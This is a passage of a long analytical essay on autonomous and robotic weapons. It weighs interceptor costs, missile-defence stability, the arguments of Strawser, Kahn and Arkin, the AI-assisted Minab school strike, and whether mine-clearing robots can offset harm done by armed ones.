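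The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Over that many sorties, a system that mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile would make about two such mistakes on average. A Phalanx far out at sea encounters many fewer friendly aircraft, so its record can't show that automatic fire would be safe over a crowded battlefield.

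Similar errors still happen. New Lines Magazine recounts that in December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook an American jet for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. The crew ejected safely.

An interceptor can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. On 9 March 2026, an explosion over a neighbourhood in Bahrain injured 32 people and damaged more than 60 homes. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair used videos and photographs of the damage to conclude, with moderate to high confidence, that an American-operated Patriot interceptor had mostly caused it. They think the interceptor probably misfired. Bahrain first blamed an Iranian drone, and later said the interceptor had hit a drone.

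### A $3,000 drone against a $35,000 one

A Shahed costs about $35,000, according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*. Ukrainian interceptor drones cost up to $3,000 on average. If one interceptor in three succeeds, stopping a Shahed takes three interceptors and costs $9,000, about a quarter of what the attacker spent. The defender spends less than the attacker as long as more than about 9 per cent of interceptors succeed.

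Other interceptors are less cost-effective. The American Merops costs about $15,000, according to C4ISRNET (2026), so it needs to succeed 43 per cent of the time to break even. Even if it never misses, a $500,000 air-to-air missile costs 14 times as much as the Shahed it destroys. Firing one can still make sense if the drone is about to hit a power station, but RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran's Drones Carries Warnings for the UK* explains why nobody could keep doing it.

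These prices leave out radars, crews and aircraft. Ukraine's F-16s and Mirages have destroyed well over 2,500 drones, but the country can't sustain the flying hours this takes, as Justin Bronk of the defence institute RUSI points out in Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026). He would save the fighters for cruise missiles and leave most drones to cheaper defences.

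The attacker instead calculates the cost of getting one drone through. If the defences stop 95 per cent, Russia has to launch 20 drones for each one that gets through, at a cost of $700,000. If they stop 67 per cent, it needs only three. Switching to jet drones in October was therefore worthwhile for Russia unless each one cost more than about 6.7 times as much as the older kind. With Drapatyi's interception rate of 80 per cent, that limit falls to four times. Jet drones are significantly more expensive, according to the Kyiv Independent, but probably not by that much.

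### Russia's answer to the interceptors

Ukraine's success with cheap interceptors gave Russia a reason to change its drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) found that Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. The older drones fly at about 185 kilometres an hour and the newest jet models at 500 to 600, which was too fast for most interceptors of the time. Russia has also fitted some drones with infrared lamps to blind the interceptors' pilots, and others with missiles to shoot back.

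Ukraine has responded with faster interceptors, including a jet-powered one that entered service in August. This exchange looks like an arms race, but Ukraine would not necessarily be safer without interceptors. Russia was already making thousands of drones a month, and far more of them would have reached their targets without the interceptors.

The interceptors did make drone attacks harder for Russia. Jet drones are harder to build, and the number of drones Russia launched fell from 5,744 in June to 4,861 in July. But Russia also fired 376 cruise and ballistic missiles in July, the most in any month since 2022, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026). Better defence against drones may have pushed Russia towards missiles, which are individually more dangerous.

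### The 1972 treaty and Golden Dome

Between nuclear powers, even a defence that lets many warheads through can alarm a rival. Suppose one country has 1,000 nuclear warheads and its rival builds a defence that stops 60 per cent of incoming warheads. The defence would seem almost useless against a full attack, because 400 warheads would get through. But if the rival struck first and destroyed 800, the first country would have only 200 left to retaliate with, and just 80 would get through. To be sure of landing 200, as it could have without the defence, the first country would need 2,500 warheads, assuming the first strike still destroyed 80 per cent of them. The defence works best for a country that attacks first, which is why Jervis classed the defence of cities as offensive.

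In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences and limited themselves to two sites each, with 100 interceptors at each site. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. Each government accepted that its cities would stay exposed so that neither would need more missiles to be sure it could retaliate.

The history only partly supports the theory. The two countries' combined stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s despite the treaty, and it kept shrinking for years after the United States withdrew in 2002. But when Vladimir Putin unveiled new nuclear weapons in 2018, including a hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, he presented them as an answer to American missile defence. Russia may have wanted some of them anyway, but they are the kind of weapon the theory predicts, since their main advantage is getting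 past defences.

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in 2025, has revived the same dispute. It would protect the whole country, partly with interceptors in orbit. China and Russia jointly called the plan "deeply destabilizing" that May. Their statement is weak evidence that the shield frightens them, because both governments would probably object either way. New weapons designed to evade it would be stronger evidence, although both countries were already building such weapons when Trump announced it.

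Supporters argue that a partial shield could stop a small attack, such as a few missiles from North Korea, and that an enemy who can't be sure which missiles will get through is less likely to try a limited strike. This is a reasonable case for a small system, but a weaker one for interceptors in orbit, because most of the constantly moving satellites are over the wrong part of the world when a missile takes off. An American Physical Society panel estimated in 2025 that stopping ten North Korean missiles launched together would take about 16,000 orbiting interceptors. At 1,600 interceptors per missile, an attacker can add missiles far more cheaply than the defender can counter them, whereas Ukraine's $3,000 drones give the defender the cost advantage.

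### Turning an interceptor on the ground

Ukraine's Defence Ministry says that its new jet interceptor, the Alexa Spatium, can engage ground targets and helicopters as well as drones, according to the Kyiv Independent. Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Merops interceptor, also makes the Hornet attack drone, and Janes reports that most Ukrainian Hornet strikes have used AI guidance and targeting. The same engineers could work on both, though this doesn't show that the company copied software from one to the other.

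The changes needed depend on the interceptor and its new target. An interceptor drone can keep nearly the same airframe, radio link and flight controls to attack a truck, but its camera has to point down at trees and buildings instead of up at a mostly empty sky, and its recognition software needs training on trucks. Adapting a drone even to a similar job can take new hardware. Janes describes how the maker of the Bumblebee drone replaced a fixed camera with a movable one and added more cameras to make it better at catching other drones. A Phalanx would need much more work to target people on foot, because it searches for fast objects that show up well on radar, and a person walking is slow and shows up poorly.

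The conditions that make automatic fire acceptable are the hardest thing to replace. A small object flying towards Kyiv at 185 kilometres an hour, on a route where no friendly aircraft should be, is almost certainly an attacking drone with nobody aboard. An owner who used the interceptor against people on a street would lose that certainty, which is the main reason for trusting the machine to choose its own targets.

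### When defence steadies a rivalry

Israel's response to the April 2024 attack is probably the best recent example of a defence calming a crisis. The attack killed nobody, the United States urged Israel to treat the interception as a victory, and Israel replied with a small strike near Isfahan. Many more missiles got through in the October attack, and Israel replied with much heavier strikes. Two cases can't prove that interception made the difference, since Israel's other aims had also changed. But a government has more room for restraint when an attack kills few of its people.

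The same protection can make it easier to start a war. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States and Israel did so again in February 2026, after seeing that their defences could stop most of Iran's missiles. There is no public proof that this was decisive, but it would be surprising if planners had ignored it. An attack would have looked far more dangerous if Iran could have hit Israeli cities with most of its missiles.

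Defences are most likely to stabilise a rivalry when they cost less than the weapons they stop, don't threaten a nuclear rival's ability to retaliate, and give their owner little new freedom to attack. A town's short-range interceptor drones come close to meeting all three conditions. Israel's defences didn't threaten a nuclear deterrent, since Iran had no nuclear weapons, but they did give Israel more freedom to attack. Golden Dome, as planned, would cost more than the weapons it stops and would threaten a nuclear rival's ability to retaliate. A rival would also have good reason to worry that it would give the United States more freedom to attack.

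## Whether armed robots themselves save lives

Some defenders of armed robots argue that these weapons save lives directly, so the benefits of mine clearance and missile defence don't have to offset the harm armed robots do. An armed robot can replace a soldier who might die in an attack, or one who might panic and shoot a civilian. The two benefits need separate arguments, because a weapon can protect soldiers and still put more civilians in danger.

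### Strawser's duty to spare soldiers

Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, gave the best-known argument about soldiers in *Moral Predators* (2010). It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Commanders who order someone to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to a deadly risk, unless taking the risk achieves something that safer means can't.
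2. An uncrewed aircraft can carry out some missions as well as a crewed one, with no pilot on board to lose.
3. Commanders therefore have a duty to use uncrewed aircraft for those missions, as long as the missions are just.

Under this argument, anyone who wants to send a person instead of a robot must justify that choice. Strawser did not think drones raised a new moral problem. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014) quotes his view that they continue a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe".

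The first premise, that soldiers should be spared avoidable risk, is hard to reject, since few people would send an engineer to a bomb that a robot could defuse. But it applies only if the goal is good. A 2016 essay in The Brooklyn Rail, an arts and politics magazine, pointed out that this duty seems less compelling when soldiers are ordered to do something unjust. A general leading an unjust invasion could protect his troops better by calling it off.

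Strawser was writing about aircraft flown by pilots on the ground. A pilot in Nevada is already out of danger, so letting the aircraft choose its own targets would not make the pilot any safer. Autonomy protects more soldiers than remote control only where the operators are at risk, or where jamming cuts the radio link and someone has to go forward in person. Both happen in Ukraine. Strawser argued against autonomous weapons in 2015, with the philosophers Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins.

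### Getting the wounded out

Ukraine provides the most direct evidence that robots can spare soldiers. *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a wounded soldier near Dobropillia who, in autumn 2026, needed more than a litre of blood before anyone could move him. Drones brought the blood to his position, and a ground robot later carried him 14 kilometres to safer ground. In October, Ukraine released footage of a heavy six-rotor drone lifting a wounded soldier out of an area full of attack drones. Newdick (2026), in *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield*, thinks this would be a world first.

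Robots don't always keep the rescuers safe. In September a Ukrainian brigade sent a robot to collect civilians after a Russian drone hit their house, and soldiers walked the whole route with it to protect the civilians (Mukhina, 2026, *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people*). Russian drones and artillery also attack the evacuation robots, and *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) describes a rescue that took four of them. The robot sent for the civilians usually hauled ammunition, so on most days it was a lawful target. An enemy who sees such a robot from a distance may not know that it is carrying a wounded person.

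A Ukrainian company that builds both robots and armoured vehicles says that robots can't replace the vehicles (Mukhina, 2026). But Ukraine has an 80 per cent shortage of armoured vehicles for medical evacuation, so for many of the wounded the alternative to a robot is probably a stretcher or a long wait. Robots therefore contribute more than they would if there were enough vehicles.

Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 171,000 missions in the first ten months of 2026, but UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Compete in Challenges Designed to Save Soldiers' Lives* doesn't give the number of people they evacuated. The number of lives saved would differ from that count. For example, if robots evacuated 100 wounded soldiers, 30 of whom would otherwise have died, and kept five rescuers from dying on the way, they saved 35 lives.

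These rescues show that robots can take over deadly jobs, which supports Strawser's second premise. But none of them required a gun, so they are evidence for protective robots rather than armed ones. Ukraine's failed robot assault of November 2026 is better evidence for armed robots, because Ukraine lost machines where it might otherwise have lost a platoon.

### Kahn's paradox

Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that fully protecting soldiers might undermine their right to kill. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong as individuals, many of them conscripts. Kahn thought this permission comes from the danger each side poses to the other, which gives both a right of self-defence. When one side fights in complete safety, its enemies no longer threaten it and the permission loses its basis. The fighting is then more like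 policing, and police may not kill people merely for belonging to an enemy army.

The natural reply to Kahn's paradox is that people may defend others as well as themselves. A drone pilot safe in a bunker may destroy a gun to protect the town it is shelling. The paradox is therefore most troubling where the enemy isn't about to hurt anyone, as in some targeted killings far from any battlefield.

Robots also rarely make a war free of risk. The United States began its 2026 war on Iran with a huge wave of AI-supported strikes. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months later.

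### Whether governments use safer force more often

The signatories of the 2015 letter worried that a government which expects few casualties will go to war more readily. If they were right, robots could save soldiers in every battle and still increase the number of people who die. Suppose an operation would kill ten of a country's soldiers and 30 other people. With robots, it kills two soldiers and the same number of other people, so the government carries out four such operations instead of one. The country loses eight soldiers instead of ten, and its leaders can truthfully say that robots saved soldiers' lives, but the number of other people killed rises from 30 to 120.

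The evidence on whether governments behave this way is thin. The United States carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and it probably would not have sent ground troops on as many raids. This suggests that drones made force easier to use, but it doesn't show by how much, because the United States might have used cruise missiles or crewed aircraft for some of the same attacks.

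Robots can also make it easier to avoid a war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said the strike might have killed 150 people, which was not proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that when military personnel played out crises, teams that lost a drone escalated less than teams that lost a crewed aircraft. He accepted that drones may also make governments readier to begin operations. Drones could easily have both effects, leading to more small uses of force but fewer that grow into wars. Nobody has shown which effect is larger. The drones in both cases had human operators, so neither case is direct evidence about autonomous weapons.

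Even if armed robots save more lives among soldiers than they take among civilians, the two groups usually come from different countries. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat. Its aircraft mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of many Serbian weapons. Critics argued that pilots at that height could not see well enough to avoid civilians. According to Human Rights Watch, about 500 civilians died in the campaign. Nobody knows how many of them would have lived if the aircraft had flown lower.

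Tom Simpson, the Oxford philosopher who rejected the distinction between offensive and defensive killer robots, thinks fairness matters more than the total number of deaths. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that the crucial question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and that some killer robots would. A robot that saved ten soldiers but caused the deaths of ten civilians presumably would not, even though the total number of deaths would be the same.

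Robots could ease the conflict between protecting pilots and protecting people on the ground. An uncrewed aircraft can fly low for a better look without putting a pilot at risk.

### Arkin's case for machines without fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has built a whole case for armed robots on this kind of advantage. In outline:

1. Soldiers kill civilians unlawfully partly because they are frightened, angry or grieving for a friend.
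2. A robot has none of these feelings. It also has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, even if someone shoots at it.
3. A robot could recognise lawful targets at least as well as a soldier does.
4. Robots would therefore kill fewer civilians.

Good evidence supports the first premise. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilans, for example by hitting them or needlessly destroying their property. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Arkin asks only that robots follow the laws of war better than people do, and in some units people follow them poorly. The robots wouldn't need to be perfect or have a full moral sense.

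The second premise is incomplete because soldiers also feel pity. Some refuse to fire on a crowd, so a dictator who wants a massacre has to worry that his troops will disobey. Arkin's robots could in principle refuse unlawful orders too, but only if the government that bought them left that feature on.

The biggest gap is in recognising targets. Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing images and planning strikes, could reportedly identify a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good weather in 2024, and 30 per cent in snow, according to the Brennan Center, a legal think tank in New York. Bloomberg reported that year that human analysts managed about 84 per cent. Image recognition has improved a great deal since, and machines may have caught up with the analysts on tanks. But fighters are harder to identify than tanks because they may look exactly like civilians.

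Arkin's conclusion could be badly wrong in a town even if it is true in a trench, because even good recognition software can mistake many of a town's civilians for fighters. Suppose that software sorts fighters from civilians correctly 95 per cent of the time. On a stretch of trenches with 100 fighters and two farmers, it would correctly identify 95 fighters and probably mistake neither farmer for one. In a town with 100 fighters and 10,000 civilians, it would also identify 95 fighters, but it would mistake 500 civilians for fighters.

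Arkin is more cautious than many people who cite him. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he treats it as an open question whether robots can follow the laws of war as well as soldiers can. He lists a lower threshold for war, hacking and misuse among the ethical objections to armed robots, and warns against deploying them before anyone has examined the consequences.

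### What the United States proposed in 2018

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for those talks, urged members to encourage the technology instead of banning it. Its case is more concrete than Arkin's because it relies on things that armies already do or are developing. The table lists the paper's five ways of sparing civilians, with an example of each.

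| Benefit | Example | Does it need a weapon that chooses its own targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions that make themselves harmless | Anti-aircraft shells that destroy themselves if they miss | No |
| Knowing where civilians are | AI that searches hours of drone video | No |
| Predicting the effects of an attack | Software that estimates damage to civilians in minutes | No |
| Automatic targeting | The CBU-105, a bomb whose small warheads look for tanks and other armoured vehicles | Yes, within the area where a person drops it |
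| Less need to shoot back at once | Scouting robots, and guns that destroy incoming rockets | Only the guns, which fire at objects |

Most of the benefits don't depend on autonomous weapons, so a government could ban weapons that choose people as targets and still keep nearly everything listed in the table.

The argument for automatic targeting is mainly about accuracy. Accurate weapons let an army use fewer bombs with smaller warheads, which benefits people living near the target. During the Vietnam War, for example, American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge for seven years, with hundreds of flights, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This is strong evidence for guided bombs, but because a person chose the target, it shows almost nothing about letting a weapon decide what to attack.

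The American argument about shooting back is better than it may sound, because troops under fire have little time to check who is in a building, while a patrol that sends a robot ahead can wait. The argument rests on Arkin's point about self-preservation but does not depend on his assumption about recognition, since a soldier can watch through the robot's camera and decide whether to fire.

### Surrender, dignity and blame

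The laws of war forbid attacking someone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and recognising either can require a good deal of understanding. A man lying still in a ditch may be dying or taking aim. In 2023 near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier used gestures to plead with a Ukrainian drone. Its operators understood him, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and took him prisoner. An autonomous weapon might recognise raised hands, but nobody had programmed a signal for what he did. (If armies did agree on a signal, some soldiers would use it to get close to the machines and destroy them.)

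Opponents also object that a machine can't appreciate what it is taking when it kills someone, because it registers the victim only as sensor readings. A better safety record would not answer this objection, which isn't about how many people die. But the victim may be no worse off than someone killed by an artillery shell or by a soldier in a rage. Opponents can reply that a person at least decided to fire the shell and could have decided otherwise.

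The philosopher Rob Sparrow objected in 2007 that when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it, it seems unfair to blame the programmer, who didn't intend it, or the commander, who couldn't predict it, and pointless to blame the machine. Simpson and Müller answer that the public can regulate how engineers design and build these weapons, as it does with other dangerous products. Regulation could provide compensation and safer designs, but it may not satisfy a victim's family who want someone to stand trial.

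Human decisions don't guarantee accountability either, as the attack on a school in Iran shows.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. UN News reported in March that more than 168 people had died. A UN fact-finding mission later put the toll at 157, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

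The missiles were not autonomous weapons, because they did not select their own target. Maven helps people choose targets and plan attacks. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines radar, satellite images and intercepted messages into one picture, and proposes which unit should strike and with which weapon. But people approve the strike and launch the missile.

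Accounts of what went wrong disagree about AI's part:

- In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people. The site was probably on a list that analysts had compiled over decades, and they missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. An internet search would have turned up the school.
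- The Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note because the military's systems weren't connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
- In October, Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then recommended it for attack. Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, as EconoTimes summarises.

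Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People probably made the original error and failed to correct it. Maven then seems to have passed it on, and may have made it harder to catch by cutting the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. A slower process might still have missed it, since the record had apparently been wrong for years.

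Arkin's robots would not have helped the children in Minab. As far as anyone has reported, fear and revenge played no part in the strike, and the missiles hit the building the military had chosen. That building was the wrong target, so more accurate missiles would not have prevented the mistake. An autonomous weapon using the same target list would have hit it too, unless it could recognise a school and was allowed to abort the strike.

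Albergotti thinks that software would probably not have made the analysts' mistake, because it can compare far more images than people can. US Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This resembles a 2018 US proposal to use AI to make commanders more aware of civilians, which gave the project that became Maven as an example. The same technology can find schools or targets, and the military mostly wanted it to find targets on the first day of the war.

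### Weapons that have chosen their own targets

There are few documented attacks on people by weapons that chose their own targets. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters the previous year. The panel described the drone as programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish that it had killed anyone in this mode. The manufacturer said that an operator has to approve each attack. There is a stronger case that Russia's V2U drone has attacked people autonomously, but the evidence for its autonomy comes mainly from Ukrainian intelligence, and there is no public count of the people it has killed.

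The UN's figures on civilians in Ukraine can't fill this gap, because they sort casualties by type of weapon and not by who or what chose the target. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) gives these figures for October 2026:

| Weapon | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Share of all casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 | 55% |
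| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 19% |
| Glide bombs | 92 | 331 | 18% |
| All causes | 372 | 1,981 | 100% |

Short-range drones had caused even more casualties in September, 562 (EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026)). The mission counts only cases it can verify and has little access to occupied territory, so the real totals are higher.

Most short-range drones have an operator who watches live video until impact. The operator usually has a better view than a gunner and is in far less danger, so by Arkin's reasoning fewer civilians should die. Yet a UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately hunted civilians around Kherson, and that the killings were crimes against humanity.

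Both sides can use this finding. Arkin could say that people chose to commit these murders and that a properly programmed machine would not have. His opponents can answer that the same army would write the machine's program. The opponents' argument seems stronger here, because if the cruelty is a policy and not a lapse, replacing the operator doesn't remove it.

### A fair test against human soldiers

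No army appears to have published a comparison that would settle Arkin's claim. A fair one would test an autonomous weapon against both a soldier at the scene and a remote operator using the same cameras. The comparison with the operator matters more, because the operator is also out of danger and can also wait before firing. If the autonomous weapon does better than the frightened soldier but no better than the operator, the benefit comes from distance and good sensors, and an army could get it without autonomy.

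The test would have to count deaths among civilians and surrendering soldiers for each objective achieved, with separate counts for trenches and towns. Counting deaths per shot would make a machine that fires often look safer than it is. The test would also need independent investigators, because an army that mistakes a civilian for a fighter tends to record the death as a fighter's.

Serious errors may be rare, which makes it hard to show that a machine commits fewer of them than soldiers do. If soldiers unlawfully kill someone in one attack out of 1,000, a machine would need about 3,000 attacks without such a killing before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that its rate was lower. A software update could then change its behaviour and make much of that record irrelevant. Errors may also come in clusters. A soldier who panics endangers the people nearby, but thousands of drones running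 the same program could all make the same mistake at once, particularly once an enemy has learned how to provoke it.

Finally, the number of attacks matters as much as the harm each one does. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within a month. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that armies use these targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If better technology halves civilian deaths per strike but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half.

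## Whether good done by one robot can make up for harm done by another

Even if autonomous weapons kill more civilians than they spare, someone who accepts the offset claim can point to the people mine-clearing robots save. This reply assumes that good done in one place can make up for harm done elsewhere. Philosophers have examined that assumption most closely for carbon offsets, in which someone who causes greenhouse gas emissions pays to remove or prevent the same amount.

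### How a carbon offset works

In *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change* (2012), the Oxford philosopher John Broome distinguishes duties of goodness from duties of justice. A duty of goodness requires people to make the world better, but no particular person can demand that they do. A duty of justice gives a particular person a right, such as the right not to suffer harm for someone else's convenience. Broome thinks rich people's emissions violate this right. But if a traveller emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and pays a company to remove another tonne from the air, the total stays the same. On his account, the traveller has avoided doing harm and owes no one compensation. He put the price at around ten dollars a tonne, but admitted that it is hard to be sure the reductions people pay for happen.

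Other offsets leave the harm in place and add a benefit. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson explain the difference with the example of a man who drops a brick above a woman's foot. The table adds a rough equivalent for a government with an autonomous weapon.

| What the man does next | Result | Equivalent for the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Catches the brick | Nobody gets hurt | Calling off a mistaken attack in time |
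| Pays her hospital bill | The victim gets something back | Paying a dead civilian's family |
| Gives to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet | Other people avoid a similar injury | Clearing mines in another country |
| Gives to UNICEF | Other people get a different benefit | Buying vaccines for another country |

Broome puts carbon offsets in the top row. John and colleagues put most of them in the third row, because the weather is so chaotic that emitting gas over the Atlantic and removing it in the Congo changes which storms form and whom they kill. Mine clearance belongs in the third row on any view, because it does nothing for the people a weapon hits.

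### Three conditions, applied to mine clearance

A good deed must be additional to make up for a harm. Barry and Cullity, in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022), ask when a risky act and a risk-reducing one are acceptable as a pair. Berkey describes their main cases in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* A man goes boating and releases enough toxin to cause, on average, one death from cancer in the town downstream. He also runs a machine that removes the same amount of toxin from the river, so the two acts together seem acceptable. But if the townspeople had already paid him to remove that toxin, he can't also use the work to excuse his boating.

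The Mine Ban Treaty requires its members to clear the minefields on their own territory. A member that does so is keeping a promise, and can't also count the clearance as making up for harm done by its weapons. A donor that pays to clear mines it didn't lay has a better claim to be making up for harm, but only through clearance that wouldn't have happened without its money. Thomas Foerster mentions a similar restriction in *Moral Offsetting*, that nobody can make up for eating meat by not murdering people, however important it is not to murder.

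The good also has to have some link to the harm. Foerster's main example is Jeff, who eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities to make up for it. Under Foerster's definition, this counts as an attempt at offsetting only because Jeff donates for that purpose. People who add up the good and harm done by robots often combine the work of largely unrelated organisations. If a charity clears a minefield and a defence ministry builds a drone, the ministry can't offset its harm by pointing to the charity's work. A government could create a link by paying to clear an extra hectare for every weapon it buys, but it would have to show that the hectare would not have been cleared otherwise.

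Even a linked and additional benefit may be of the wrong kind to cancel the harm. Carbon offsets look plausible because the climate responds to the total amount of gas, whoever emitted it. A mine in Cambodia and an attack drone in Europe don't add to a shared total. An army can cancel its own mine-laying by removing the mines before anyone steps on them, but clearing mines can't undo a drone attack.

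Removing someone else's weapon would come closer to making up for deploying one's own. A government might pay a neighbour to scrap 100 attack drones and then deploy 100 of its own. Barry and Cullity would give it no credit, just as they give none to a boater who pays his neighbour to stay at home and then pollutes the river himself. Berkey agrees if there is no clean way to go boating, because the man would be using his neighbour's bad intentions to excuse his own conduct. But if he could have extracted his toxin for the same price, Berkey finds it hard to see why paying the neighbour is so much worse. The argument over the drones therefore depends on whether the government could acceptably have deployed them in the first place.

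Foerster also separates making an act permissible from making up for the blame, and he thinks the second is possible. If Jeff gave a kidney to a stranger, partly out of concern for them, he might deserve more praise for that than blame for eating meat. A company that makes both clearance robots and weapons might likewise deserve credit overall, but it would still have to answer for the weapons separately.

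### The separability argument

Walsh's use of mine clearance in the debate, as a benefit available without autonomous weapons, can be set out in four steps:

1. Governments and charities can have mine-clearing robots without anyone building autonomous weapons.
2. Clearance would therefore save the same people whether or not the weapons existed.
3. A benefit that people would get either way is no reason to choose one option over the other.
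4. Mine clearance is therefore no reason to build the weapons.

The argument leaves open whether other reasons, such as deterring an invasion, are good enough. It should also persuade people who care only about net good, because if Jeff can both give the $200 and stop eating meat, doing both does more good than only giving the money.

Foerster notes that, on a view called actualism, whether Jeff may eat meat and donate depends on what he would actually do otherwise. If he would keep the $200 whenever he gave up meat, eating meat and donating may be permissible. A legislator can face a similar choice when a defence bill funds both clearance and weapons and will pass whole or not at all. Voting for it might then be the legislator's best option. But the leaders who could split the bill can't justify the weapons by citing their own refusal to split it.

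The first step of the argument is the most open to objection. Foerster describes someone who must step on a man's foot to get past him and rescue five people. He doesn't count this as offsetting, because the rescue is impossible without the injury. If mine clearance similarly depended on autonomous weapons, its benefits would count in the weapons' favour. Defenders of military robotics rely on a similar idea when they reply that armies pay for the research, run the testing grounds and keep the factories open, and that humanitarian tools are a spin-off.

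### Two detectors from different sponsors

The best evidence for the spin-off reply comes from a European study of why so little demining research reached the field. In *Technology Transfer Bottlenecks and Lessons Learned in Humanitarian Demining*, Bruschini, Sahli and colleagues (2008) found that the prospect of military sales had justified the cost of developing handheld detectors that combine a metal detector with ground-penetrating radar. There were too few humanitarian buyers to justify it on their own. According to one case study they cite, the whole humanitarian market could not cover the cost of a fairly simple improvement to a metal detector.

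Two of these detectors allow an unusually direct comparison. The HALO Trust has used both in Cambodian minefields. Neither is a robot, but a clearance robot needs the same kind of sensors.

An American company developed the HSTAMIDS mine detector specifically for the US military, which began using it in 2003. Humanitarian deminers first took it into a minefield in April 2006 (Boshoff and Cresci, 2008, *The HALO Trust and HSTAMIDS*). The British firm ERA Technology began developing another detector, MINEHOUND, in 2001 after watching humanitarian deminers at work. Britain's aid ministry sponsored its early trials in Angola, Bosnia and Cambodia in 2005 and 2006 (Daniels, Braunstein and Nevard, 2014, *Using MINEHOUND in Cambodia and Afghanistan*). The German foreign ministry collaborated on the trials, and MINEHOUND went on sale in late 2006 (Daniels, Curtis and colleagues, 2007, *MINEHOUND*).

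| HALO's results in Cambodia | HSTAMIDS | MINEHOUND |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2006 to June 2008 | August 2010 to December 2013 |
| Area cleared (square metres) | 604,375 | 573,109 |
| Metal signals | 1,423,902 | 661,890 |
| Signals dismissed as scrap | 95.2% | 92% |
| Explosives found | 5,610 mines | 845 mines and other items |

These figures can't show which detector is better, because HSTAMIDS worked on ground with about twice as much metal and six times as many mines. They also come from people who made, promoted or used the detectors. But they show that a detector developed for deminers, with trials sponsored by an aid ministry, could do much the same job as the military one. It was ready for sale within months of the military detector's first humanitarian use.

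The military can therefore claim credit for a head start, because HALO had the American HSTAMIDS detector for four years before it began using MINEHOUND in Cambodia. MINEHOUND roughly doubled the pace of clearance where there was a lot of scrap metal. If HSTAMIDS did the same, ordinary detectors would have cleared about half as much land in those 26 months, so HSTAMIDS added about 30 hectares. This is a rough guess, and it leaves out an important advantage of HSTAMIDS, which found a badly corroded mine that none of the metal detectors HALO tried could detect.

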